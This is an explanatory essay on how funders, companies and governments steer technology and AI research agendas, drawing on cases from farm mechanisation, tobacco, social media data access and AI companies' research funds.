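# How Companies and Governments Set the Agenda of Technology Research: Technology-First and Community-First Problem Framing

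## What a research agenda is, and two ways of framing a problem

A research agenda is the set of questions that a field, a funder or an institution treats as worth studying. In artificial intelligence (AI), the agenda has for decades included how to recognise objects in images and how to translate between languages. Researchers could also study whether a welfare office should use a prediction system at all, though many computer scientists would consider that outside their field. Academics only partly decide what goes on the agenda. Government agencies and companies pay for much of the research, companies hold much of the data and computing power needed for AI research, and people from both sit on committees that decide which research to support.

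Critics of this arrangement, including some computing researchers, argue that it pulls research towards technologies that companies and governments already want and away from the problems of the people affected by the results. Industry and government reply that companies often know which problems matter in practice, and that an elected government is entitled to direct public money to public purposes. To judge between these views, it helps to know how researchers and funders choose problems, which they do mostly through routine calls for proposals, forms and committees.

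### From a call for proposals to a promotion

Before a researcher can apply for money, a funder has to decide what to offer it for. Funders consult advisory committees, workshops and reports when making this decision. In US computing, the Computing Community Consortium brings researchers together to develop ideas for future research. According to *Visioning Workshop Report Released* (Griffin, 2024), it aims to build consensus around research visions and then work with funding organisations to move them "toward funding initiatives". Anyone who attends such a meeting, whether from a company, an agency or a tenants' union, can influence the topics long before anyone writes a proposal.

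The funder then publishes a solicitation, a call for proposals that states which topics it will pay for. The wording can exclude a question without anyone intending it. For example, a call for "AI to reduce hospital waiting times" covers many AI systems but not a study concluding that the hospital needs more nurses. A company or agency that co-funds the programme or advises on the text influences the agenda at this stage.

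Researchers write proposals to fit the call. A panel, usually made up largely of other academics, scores the proposals against written criteria, and the funder's staff make the awards. The US National Science Foundation, for example, asks reviewers about a proposal's intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", meaning its benefit to society. Reviewers from computing can recognise a clever method but are less well placed to say whether the people it is meant for want it. Many projects also need something besides money, such as a dataset, access to a working system, or a letter from a partner who promises to use the results. Whoever can provide these can agree to one study and refuse another.

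Researchers think about publication and promotion before they start a project, so both can affect the research agenda without any pressure from a company or agency. Computing journals and conferences reward new methods, so a finding that a telephone line would work as well as new software may be hard to publish. Promotion committees count papers and grants, which gives junior academics good reason to avoid a project whose first year is spent meeting with residents.

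*Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report that includes advice to funders, also discusses solicitations, review panels, review criteria and promotion. It contrasts two ways of framing a problem.

### Technology-first and community-first

Framing a problem means deciding what the problem is, whose problem it is and what would count as solving it. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues object to research that is "technology-first, rather than community-first", with face recognition as one example. Technology-first research starts from a technology and looks for problems it could solve, or for uses that would justify it. Community-first research starts from a problem as the affected people define it. "Community" here means the people who bear a technology's effects but have not shaped how it is made or governed.

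Suppose patients keep missing appointments at a public clinic. A technology-first team starts with a method, such as machine-learning prediction, and trains a model on past records to flag the patients least likely to turn up, so the clinic can double-book their slots. The team and the clinic's managers define success, probably as accurate predictions and fewer empty slots. A community-first team starts by asking the patients why they miss appointments. They might answer that the clinic closes before their shifts end. Success then means that more of them see a doctor, and the patients help judge whether that has happened.

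The useful change here may be evening opening hours, with no new technology. The community-first team can accept "do not build it" as a result, but for the technology-first team it would mean a failed project, since the grant and the planned paper both depend on a model. The framing does not determine whether a project is good. Double-booking might help the clinic's patients as a whole, and patients who are asked what they want may well ask for software.

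The contrast between technology-first and community-first framing comes from a workshop that the Computing Community Consortium held in May 2023 and reported on in March 2024. The organisers were Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, Timnit Gebru of the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin. About half of the 53 participants were computing researchers, and half were community members and advocates. The report raises two concerns about who sets the agenda. One is that companies are overrepresented in the process. The other is that governments fund research on systems they run themselves, so the body that would have to act on an unwelcome finding helps decide what researchers look for.

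The organisers deliberately invited nobody from industry or government, although the participant list includes one name from Google and one from a state senator's office. This was unusual, since the Computing Community Consortium (2024) describes the goal for its events as having "as many stakeholders at the table as possible". The exception is defensible because people who depend on a company's data or an agency's grants may speak more freely when neither is in the room. But it also meant that hardly anyone present could explain why companies and agencies choose the problems they do, or dispute what others said about those choices. The National Science Foundation, a government funder, supported the work, so people who receive public money do not always stay silent about it.

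The two concerns are best read as testimony. The participants included people with direct experience of the technologies in question, and their accounts are evidence that the problem exists for some. A workshop of 53 people cannot show how common the problem is, or whether leaving communities out causes technology-first research. A much older case, from agriculture, is documented more extensively.

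### The tomato harvester

In 1949 Jack Hanna, a vegetable-crops researcher at the University of California's Davis campus, began working with an engineer, Coby Lorenzen, on a machine to pick tomatoes for canning. According to the historian Carolyn de la Peña (2013), colleagues ridiculed the pair for nearly a decade, and they had little money and no research assistance. Existing tomatoes burst on the blades, clung to the vine or collapsed under the weight of others in the bin, so Hanna bred new ones and learned, in his words, to "look at a plant mechanically". Flavour, liquid content and appearance became secondary. In 1959 Hanna and Lorenzen produced a thick-skinned oval tomato, the vf-145, and a machine that could pick it.

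Growers had shown little interest until then because they had cheap labour. The Bracero Program brought Mexican contract workers to the United States for the harvest from 1942 to 1964, and in its last years they made up most of California's tomato pickers. When Congress began to question the programme in 1959, growers paid to speed up the harvester's development. The machine spread quickly once the programme ended. By de la Peña's figures, about 60 machines picked one percent of the state's industrial crop in 1963, and more than 1,450 picked 95 percent five years later.

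Hanna and Lorenzen's work closely fits the definition of technology-first research, because they started from a machine and spent ten years finding a tomato to suit it. But growers could fairly reply that they had a real problem, the coming loss of their pickers, and that the university solved it. Either way, success meant intact tomatoes in a bin at a lower cost per ton, a measure that farmworkers and small growers had no part in choosing.

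The machines cost between $50,000 and $200,000 each, so a grower needed a lot of land to make one pay. It is unclear how many growers this drove out. de la Peña writes that most of the farmers growing tomatoes in 1960 were gone by 1967, and the food-journalism organisation FERN puts the loss at 80 percent. The plaintiffs in a later lawsuit spoke of 3,500 growers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* (1987). Yet California had only about 1,070 canning-tomato growers in 1964, when machines still picked less than four percent of the crop, and about 845 in 1975. Either many small growers had left before the harvester arrived, or the sources' figures measure different things. The concentration of land is easier to establish: the average grower's tomato acreage rose from roughly 130 acres in 1964 to 350 in 1975.

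The fullest account of the workers' losses came from their union, the United Farm Workers. In The Nation's *The Farm Workers’ Next Battle* (1978), the union counted 50,000 harvest workers in 1964 and 18,000 in 1972. The number recovered to 27,000 by 1976 as acreage grew, but by then growers were buying electronic sorters that cut each machine's crew from 15–20 people to 2–6. These figures probably overstate the harvester's own effect. Most of the 1964 pickers were braceros, whose programme was ending anyway, and without a machine some of the crop might have moved to Mexico. Canneries also hired more people as production rose, so Charlton, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, regard the overall effect on the farm labour market as unknown. The pickers who lost work did not necessarily get the cannery jobs.

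The evidence on prices seems to conflict. The union pointed out that a can of tomatoes had gone up 111 percent since 1964, against 90 percent for food in general, while Charlton and colleagues write that consumers gained from lower prices. But the price of a can also covers metal, fuel and the canner's margin, and a before-and-after comparison doesn't show what tomatoes would have cost if people had kept picking them by hand. In models that compare the industry with and without the harvester, growers sell at lower prices with it. How much of that reduction reached shoppers is less certain.

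The agricultural economists Schmitz and Seckler (1970) estimated in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* that the gains from cheaper harvesting were about ten times the money spent developing the harvester, a gross social return of around 1,000 percent. The return was still highly favourable after they subtracted the wages that displaced workers lost. Those who gained could therefore have made up the lost wages in full and still come out well ahead.

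The pickers had no organisation at the time, and Schmitz and Seckler note that nobody demanded compensation or paid it. Compensation would not have changed the calculated total, because it would only have moved money from winners to losers. (G − L)/R is the same whether the workers receive everything they lost or nothing. A project can therefore pass an honestly conducted cost-benefit test by a wide margin while the people who lose from it get none of the gain. According to Charlton and colleagues, in most cases nobody even identified the losers.

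Langdon Winner, a political theorist, discussed the harvester in the essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Without alleging a plot, Winner argued that university science, invention and corporate profit had come to reinforce one another over a long period, so that research kept producing things that suited those who already had economic power, and anyone who objected looked like an enemy of progress. The ten years of ridicule at Davis fit this account a little awkwardly, since big growers were hardly pressing for the machine in 1955. Winner's point about objectors holds up well. The union told the university's governing board, the regents, that it did not oppose mechanisation but wanted programmes for the displaced workers and an independent study of what the research was doing to them. The university's vice president for agriculture replied that the university did not "compensate losers".

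In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project, a group that supported small farmers and the rural poor, sued the university together with farmworkers. By 1987 only one of their main claims remained, which concerned the Hatch Act of 1887, the law that provides federal money for agricultural research. That year, the Los Angeles Times reported, a trial judge held that the act required the university to give primary consideration to small family farmers, and gave it 90 days to plan how to revise its $116-million-a-year research programme. University lawyers objected that this threatened academic freedom and would politicise research.

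The California Court of Appeal's *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California* (1989) reversed the judgment, finding that the Hatch Act did not require the kind of review the trial judge had ordered. The court did not decide whether the research had hurt anyone, and it noted that the trial court had made no finding on that either. According to the ruling, several levels of the university's administration reviewed each proposal for scientific merit, and the US Department of Agriculture then checked it against the purposes of the act. The university acknowledged that it had no process for assessing the consequences of its research for any particular group, and argued that projects should be selected on scientific merit alone.

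The plaintiffs lost, but the case seems to have had some effect on the agenda. FERN credits it with leading to funding for local and, later, sustainable food programmes.

### Steering the questions and biasing the answers

Hanna and Lorenzen's machine picked tomatoes at a lower cost, and nobody has shown that their research was unsound. The complaint against the university was about which questions it worked on, not whether its answers were correct.

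A sponsor biases an answer when the question is already fixed and the study's design, analysis or reporting favours the result the sponsor wants. For instance, a drug company might test its product against too low a dose of a rival drug. Steering happens earlier, when the sponsor chooses which questions to fund, and the researchers may then answer those questions with complete honesty. Replication, access to the raw data and published analysis plans can expose a biased answer, but they help little against steering because they can't be used to check studies that were never carried out.

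Social scientists use the term "undone science" for research that affected groups want but that funders and institutions leave unfunded or ignore. Sometimes there is a record of people asking for such research, and the farmworkers' case is unusually well documented. In 1977 their union backed a state bill to require a social impact study before public money went into mechanisation research. The bill died in committee, and the university opposed a similar requirement in budget hearings. Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land*, a 1978 article by members of the group that later sued, reports that a university vice president admitted that none of the university's 1,500 agricultural scientists studied the impact of its research.

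Every funder steers research, since money spent on one question is not available for another, so steering is not misconduct. The argument is over who steers and on whose behalf. Steering does not always involve company money. By The Nation's figures for 1975–76, the agricultural industry directly supplied only 6.5 percent of the university's funding for mechanisation research. Another 17.6 percent came from marketing orders, which raise money from a crop's producers or handlers, and 69.5 percent came from the state's general fund. A search for company grants would have found only a small part of the growers' influence, because taxpayers paid for most of the research that served them.

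## How company money selects questions and researchers

A company grant pays for a study and also helps the researcher's career. The company chooses among researchers who are already at work, and those it chooses can hire assistants, run more studies and publish more papers. Universities promote people who publish, journals ask them to review papers, and students come to them to train. Although nobody has told any of them what to find, after some years more people in the field use the funded researchers' methods and ask similar questions.

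### Industrial selection

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), the philosophers of science Holman and Bruner use the history of medicine and a mathematical model to argue that industry money can bias a research community "without corrupting any particular individual". Their argument requires two conditions, both common. Researchers must differ in their methods, so that some are more likely than others to get a result the company likes. The field must also reward merit, which committees tend to judge by output. In industrial selection, a company funds researchers whose methods already suit it, which gives them an advantage in a competition that everyone regards as fair.

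*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example involving drugs that steady an irregular heartbeat. It reports that drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to find these drugs safe and effective, and that many of those scientists became prominent because of that funding. A study could measure whether a drug suppressed irregular beats or whether patients lived longer. Counting beats was quicker, and the drugs did well on that measure. In 1989, a large US trial that counted deaths found that patients who took either of two of these drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo.

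As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 100 researchers study whether a product causes harm, and each publishes one paper. Half use a method that finds harm in 20 percent of studies, and half use one that finds it in 60 percent. A company then pays for the researchers using the first method to publish twice as much. The next 100 researchers choose between the methods in proportion to how many papers they see using each, and the company keeps doubling the output of those who use the first.

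| Stage | Papers, 20-percent method | Papers, 60-percent method | Share of papers finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 50 | 50 | 40% |
| Company doubles one group's output | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Next 100 researchers, same funding | 133 | 33 | 28% |

After *n* rounds of funding the share is (0.2 × 2ⁿ + 0.6) / (2ⁿ + 1), which falls towards 20 percent even if every paper is honest. If the company stops paying after the first round, the share stays at 33 percent, because the new researchers have already trained on a lopsided literature.

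The toy case doesn't show which method is right. If the product is nearly harmless, the 20-percent method may be more accurate, in which case the company's money has improved the field. But the company picks methods for their results, so they would be accurate only by luck. The toy case also assumes that nobody learns from a better study. Researchers sometimes do, as they did from the heart-drug trial, though many patients had already taken the drugs by then.

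### Industrial distraction

A company can also leave its own product out of the research it funds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. Inactivity is bad for people, so these studies may be entirely correct. But a health official who finds many papers on exercise and few on sugary drinks could reasonably conclude that lack of exercise is the problem. This is an example of industrial distraction, in which sound research on other causes of a harm draws attention away from the funder's product.

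The tobacco industry used its money to select questions and researchers on a large scale, and court cases later exposed its reasons. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) retells this history to compare tobacco companies with technology companies. In 1954, after the popular press had reported studies linking smoking to lung cancer, cigarette companies took out full-page advertisements in over 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protected public health. They set up a research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, with distinguished scientists as advisers. By 1986 the council had awarded more than $130 million in grants, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers.

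Much of this research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The people who controlled the funding, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. They also paid for basic research on cancer, which did not threaten sales. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received grants, offered as proof of the industry's sense of responsibility.

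Social media harms usually depend on both the platform's design and what its users do, so a company can fund research on users in good faith. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that much of the industry's research has focused on users. In a published study, Facebook researchers held users more responsible for polarisation than the ranking algorithm. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted work on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false stories. An effective label is useful, but testing it does not establish whether the platform should have shown the story to millions of people.

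Distraction is only one possible reason for this emphasis. Platforms have given outside researchers some data on what users post but very little on how the algorithms work, so even a researcher with no company money would find it easier to study users. No one has internal documents on technology companies' grants like those that litigation forced tobacco companies to release. Abdalla and Abdalla say that they cannot prove intent. They also concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, whereas hardly anyone thinks that of cigarettes.

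### Evidence from medicine, social media and AI

*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri and colleagues, 2018) reviews 36 studies of how company sponsorship affects the choice of research topics. Nineteen compared the topics of sponsored and other research, and showed that industry tends to favour products and activities that can be sold. The other 17 used companies' internal documents, which described strategies for moving whole fields towards topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. The review is good evidence that sponsorship is associated with the choice of topic across several industries. But internal documents mostly become public when a company is in legal trouble, so the 17 studies probably describe some of the worst behaviour.

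In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) audited 295 social media articles from Science, Nature, PNAS and four related journals. They checked whether any of the 1,210 authors had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken funding from them or published with their employees. They counted a tie as disclosable if it fell within the period the journal requires authors to declare, which is three to five years depending on the journal.

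Forty-nine percent of the articles had at least one author with a disclosable tie, but readers could have identified a link to industry from the article itself in only 20 percent. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a disclosable tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues had ties of their own to declare. West was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received no money from it, and a research centre to which West and another author belong has received Microsoft funding.

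The 49 percent figure includes every article with at least one author who had a tie, though only 21 percent of authors had one. The most common tie was a past collaboration, which may have involved no money. But the audit certainly missed some funding. When the researchers compared journal editors' CVs with the public records they had relied on, those records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

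A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the ties, measured in "company-years", one for each year in which a given company funded an author or collaborated with them. Authors averaged 1.27 company-years, and the maximum was 33. Almost all authors with six or more articles in these journals had a disclosable tie, as did about a third of the academics who edited the articles.

Industrial selection could produce this pattern of a few long relationships with people who rise to positions where they judge others, but so could companies simply preferring to work with researchers who were already famous. The audit's most dramatic estimate is that about 80 percent of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This is the least secure number in the study because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who allowed journals to name them.

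The audit also sorted the articles into five topics by the earlier work they cited. Ties were about as common as expected in mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. They were unusually common in research on misinformation sharing, much of which tests why people pass on false headlines, and scarce in research on platform dynamics, the topic most likely to reveal harm from the platforms. Articles on misinformation sharing were nearly twice as numerous as those on platform dynamics, though they averaged half as many citations.

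Bak-Coleman and colleagues say only that this skew is consistent with industrial distraction. Companies were under heavy public pressure over false news after the 2016 US election, and they may have funded researchers who study sharing because the companies could use their work.

The measured share of company funding is lower in AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) examined the funding acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged company money rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit funders supported about five times as many papers as companies did. These figures are compatible with the social media audit because the audit counted any recent tie of any author, while an acknowledgement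 covers only money for that one paper.

The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. This gap matters because citations help researchers win jobs and grants. But it may partly reflect that companies recruit researchers who are already well known and produce widely cited tools, such as Meta's machine-learning library PyTorch. Funding type had a correlation of only 0.133 with citations. The paper treats this as 13.3 percent of the variation, but the correlation must be squared, which gives less than 2 percent.

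Gnewuch and colleagues give weak evidence for their further claim that company-funded research is insular. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, but publicly funded and unfunded papers cited papers in their own category at rates even further above average. Company-funded papers did cite a slightly narrower range of work. Ten fields received 77 percent of their citations, compared with 75 percent for papers with other funding and 72 percent for unfunded papers. The dataset excludes NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, and ends in 2022, before most of the investment that followed ChatGPT.

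Abdalla and Abdalla used web pages and CVs to trace the funding of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Among those who had written on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 58 percent (19 of 33) had received money directly from a large technology company. The share among AI researchers in general was also 58 percent (48 of 83). At these four universities, companies seem to have funded AI faculty broadly rather than targeting ethicists to win over critics.

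This evidence shows that company ties are common in some fields and are associated with prominence and with certain topics. It does not show whether company money changes what researchers do or goes to people who would have done the same work anyway. In the toy case, the literature shifts even though nobody changes their mind, so a field can be skewed either way, but the remedies differ. If grants change researchers, rules about grants may be enough. If companies are picking like-minded people, someone else has to fund the researchers they pass over.

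Babina and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, come closer to showing cause and effect because they followed individual researchers whose funding changed. They linked grant records from 22 US universities to patents, publications and careers, and examined what happened when federal money for a researcher's narrow field dropped sharply for a time. Private funding rose but replaced only part of the loss. The researchers published less and patented more, and their patents more often belonged to private owners.

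So a change in who pays can alter what the same people produce. But the study measured papers, patents and new companies, so it cannot show that anyone dropped a question because a sponsor disliked it. Part of the effect may also come from having less money overall. The study is still relevant to social media research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues noted in 2025 that the US government was reducing or ending its funding for that field.

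### The case for company money

Companies often know which problems matter, because they see their products fail every day. A researcher who works with one can learn that a published method is too slow to use, or that a supposedly solved problem keeps coming back. The company can also put a good result into a product millions of people use, which a journal article alone rarely achieves. Partly for this reason, even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, severe critics, do not want a wall between universities and industry.

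Meta reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. US federal grants for research on misinformation and disinformation totaled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most of Meta's budget goes to building products, but one percent of that budget would be $438 million. If universities refused all company money, some research would probably not happen.

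Companies can also fund criticism, at least of their competitors. Google once dismissed the work of a watchdog group, the Campaign for Accountability, on the grounds that its funding came from Oracle, a rival. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that this is their own argument about industry funding. The episode also suggests that competition can limit industrial selection. If a rival paid to double the output of the 60-percent group in the toy case, the share of papers finding harm would return to 40 percent. This only works when the companies' interests differ, because no rival will pay for research that could lead to regulation of the whole industry.

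### Anthropic's $200 million fund

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, promised $200 million for research on AI's impact on jobs and the economy. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reported that few details were available at the time. Six weeks later, the company published *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), which lists five priorities: how workplaces adopt AI, how people move to new work, income support for those who lose their jobs, ways to give workers a share of AI's gains, and public investment such as guaranteed jobs.

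Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with a record of running large field experiments can apply, but individuals cannot. No grant will be below $1 million, and most will be between $5 million and $30 million. If every grant fell in that range, the fund would pay for between 7 and 40 projects. The agenda names no reviewers and sets no rules on conflicts of interest. It states a preference for organisations willing to share findings publicly at key milestones, but does not require publication. It refers applicants to a separate request for proposals.

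An earlier Anthropic programme gave grants of $10,000 to $50,000, mainly to economists with strong quantitative backgrounds. The company says it found many small grants hard to manage, which is believable. But larger grants also favour large organisations. A local union branch that wanted to study how AI was affecting its members' jobs would need a large partner to apply on its behalf, and the partner would have good reason to shape the question to fit the fund.

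Some of the mechanism is therefore present, since Anthropic sets the priorities, prefers large trials and pilots, and gives a few institutions enough money to become leading voices on the subject. It is harder to say which findings would suit the company. Evidence of small job losses would weaken the case for regulating AI companies, while evidence of large losses would support the warnings of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It was clear which findings would suit the heart-drug companies, but Anthropic has no clearly favoured answer and so no obvious research method to select.

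Distraction is the more plausible worry. Most of the agenda is about how workers, firms and governments can adapt to disruption by AI, which is taken as given. None of the listed projects would examine whether an AI company should delay or limit a product to protect jobs. As with exercise and obesity, the research may be valuable and still leave out the funder's own conduct.

However, Anthropic's list includes research that a purely self-serving funder would have left out, such as studies of public ownership stakes and of taxes on computing power, automation and AI companies' profits. Anthropic also wants experiments that compare AI systems designed with workers against systems that managers impose, and it welcomes proposals outside its priorities. Many of the ideas, such as longer unemployment insurance, involve no new technology. But several come from the company's own policy framework,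 so Anthropic will be paying for tests of policies it has publicly recommended. It is therefore important that researchers can publish disappointing results without asking permission.

In the same week, OpenAI published more detailed rules for a smaller programme. The programme offers $25,000 to each project's lead researchers and $7,500 a month for an assistant, along with usage data under a confidentiality agreement (OpenAI, 2026). The first criterion for proposals is relevance to the priority questions of OpenAI's economics team, and OpenAI gives preference to people who have already published on the topic. Researchers control design and analysis but must coordinate publication with the company, which cites accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context" as its reasons. These rules resemble industrial selection more closely than anything in Anthropic's agenda does, though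 this may only be because OpenAI has written down more of its rules.

### Disclosure and arm's-length funding

The usual remedy is disclosure, but the social media audit suggests that it currently works badly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think most of the omissions are innocent, because researchers do not regard an old grant or collaboration as relevant and journals do not press them. They propose repeated prompts during submission, a database of interests shared between journals, and penalties such as retraction. These measures would tell readers who funded an article, but not which articles are missing because nobody funded them.

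Abdalla and Abdalla favour ending or severely limiting financial relationships between companies and academics, which they call sequestration. This would deal with the problem directly, but the field would lose the money and often the access that comes with it.

Holman and Bruner warn that replacing company grants with independent funding can make the bias worse unless the funding comes with additional restrictions. In the toy case, 33 percent of papers find harm after the company's first round of funding. If a public agency then pays for 50 more papers and chooses the 50 most productive researchers, it will choose exactly those the company chose, and the share will fall to 30 percent. If it funds the others, the share will return to 40 percent. Disclosure is useful because the agency must know which researchers have no company ties before it can direct money to them. However, this restriction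 will exclude some of the best people for the job.

A company can also pay for research and let somebody else decide what to fund. The tobacco industry's council, with its board of eminent scientists, seemed to work this way, so a funder can look independent without being so. Independence depends on who writes the call for proposals, who appoints the reviewers, and whether the company can stop paying when it dislikes a result. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026) announced a new fund that would hold 5 percent of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and might pay for bolder responses to job losses. The company will own the fund outright for flexibility, so the funding will not be at arm's length, though this may be a good way to give money away quickly.

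Companies can also pool their money, voluntarily or through a levy, so that no single sponsor can reward its favourites. Pooling does little to counter interests that all the sponsors share, as when California's marketing orders helped pay for farm mechanisation. A pooled fund for AI research would have the same weakness if only AI companies chose its topics, even if independent reviewers carefully chose which proposals to fund.

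## How companies' control of data, computing power and models limits outside research

Researchers can replace a company's funding more easily than they can replace data that only the company holds. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether Instagram shows more dieting posts to teenagers who already dislike their bodies, and whether this makes them feel worse. The psychologist needs a record of the posts each teenager saw, some account of why the system chose them, and ideally an experiment that changes the feed for some of the teenagers. Meta, which owns Instagram, controls all three. If Meta shares only how long each teenager spent on the app, the psychologist can write a paper about screen time but cannot answer either of the original questions.

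Researchers may replace their original question with one that the available data can answer, even if nobody forbids the original. Funders want a feasible plan, leading journals like large datasets and experiments, and doctoral students need to finish, so they all have reason to prefer the answerable question. Limits on computing power, access to AI models and jobs can change the question in the same way, though researchers have more ways around some of these limits than others.

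### Social media data

In the mid-2010s, most platforms let researchers collect posts in bulk through application programming interfaces (APIs), which allow one program to request data from another. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that platforms cut this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. Privacy was therefore a real reason for caution, but the restrictions kept growing. Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts, and X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Platforms also typically require researchers to delete any post the platform has removed, so studies of harmful content lose many of their worst examples.

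Researchers can still copy public pages automatically, but this shows what people post, not what each user sees. To study what users see, researchers need the company's help, which Facebook promised in April 2018. Charitable foundations would pay for the research, and Facebook would supply data through a new organisation, Social Science One, starting with a dataset of the web links that people shared.

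Facebook then asked for more time, citing privacy. In 2019 the foundations threatened to leave if the data did not arrive by 30 September (Poynter, 2019). The deadline passed, and that December the co-chairs and European advisers of Social Science One complained publicly that researchers had received only a reduced dataset, "extremely limited in scientific value", and that funders had begun to withdraw.

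Facebook released the full dataset in February 2020, nearly two years after promising it, according to Axios' *Facebook finally gives researchers access to promised data* (2020). King and Persily, the co-chairs, explained that it covered 38 million links and included totals for the kinds of people who had viewed and shared each one.

In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the dataset Facebook had given researchers with figures the company had published separately about its most popular posts, and found a serious flaw. The dataset included only the half or so of Facebook's US users who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*. Anyone using it to estimate how often ordinary Americans saw false news would have left out the less political half. Smith (2021) reported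 in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* that researchers had lost months of work and that some doctorates were at risk. Facebook apologised and began to correct the data.

There is no sign that the error was deliberate. Giglietto had signed the December 2019 statement, which asked for independent auditors to verify platforms' data because researchers had to take it on trust. There were no such auditors, and he caught the error only because Facebook happened to publish overlapping figures.

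### The 2020 election study

Meta gave academics much deeper access for a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which let them run experiments that no outsider could have run alone. Volunteers agreed to changes in their feeds, such as seeing posts in reverse chronological order, and the researchers measured what the volunteers saw and believed. Meta paid for the study, but the outside academics took no money from the company. They proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The lead academics had the final say over the text.

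Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed Meta's 2020 US election research partnership for three years, including more than 500 hours of meetings. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think others should use it as a model, because it had "independence by permission". Hendrix (2023) interviewed Wagner about what this meant in practice in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

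All the academics already had ties to Social Science One. They never had users' raw data on their own computers. Some wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarisation. Meta refused, though it allowed experiments that switched off or rearranged existing features. The study therefore found that a chronological feed did not reduce polarisation, but it could not test whether a better-designed feed would.

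One team asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After the journal Science had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that network data would have been possible and that another team was using some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Outside researchers can't easily ask precise questions about data they don't know exist, and former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but would probably not volunteer what they knew.

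Meta's researchers also suggested finishing the feed experiments first. They had told Wagner that these were the papers least likely to show large effects, though they were also the quickest to analyse. When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stressed the academics' "full operational and intellectual independence". Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, said the papers added to research showing little evidence that the platforms' key features alone cause harmful polarisation. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that officials at *Science* and some of the academics thought Meta was overstating the findings. Meta wanted the journal to add a question mark to its headline, "Wired to Split".

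It later emerged that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary feed during the experiments to limit false claims of voter fraud. The paper on chronological feeds did not report these changes, so its readers could not correct for them, even roughly. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent around this time. The chronological-feed paper had reported that the ordinary feed showed 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut the ordinary feed's share by 24 percent throughout the experiment and had not affected the chronological feed, the difference without them would have been only about 22 percent (0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78). This estimate probably corrects too much, because the drop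 began partway through the experiment and the two analyses defined untrustworthy content differently.

Bagchi and colleagues could do their check only because they had the dataset of shared links that Social Science One produced. As of 2024, Facebook had not updated the dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to repeat the check for a later election.

The project's newest paper, published in July 2026, found that only 1.1 percent of what the median Facebook user saw came from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods. The researchers removed posts by these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers for three months, which had no measurable effect on false beliefs, polarisation or eight other outcomes. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney calls this good science in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy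 social media is rare* (2026). Rizoiu adds that 12 of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, and that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice. Meta ended that fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so nobody can repeat the experiment there now, and people may be seeing more falsehoods than they did in 2020.

### Instagram data without the posts

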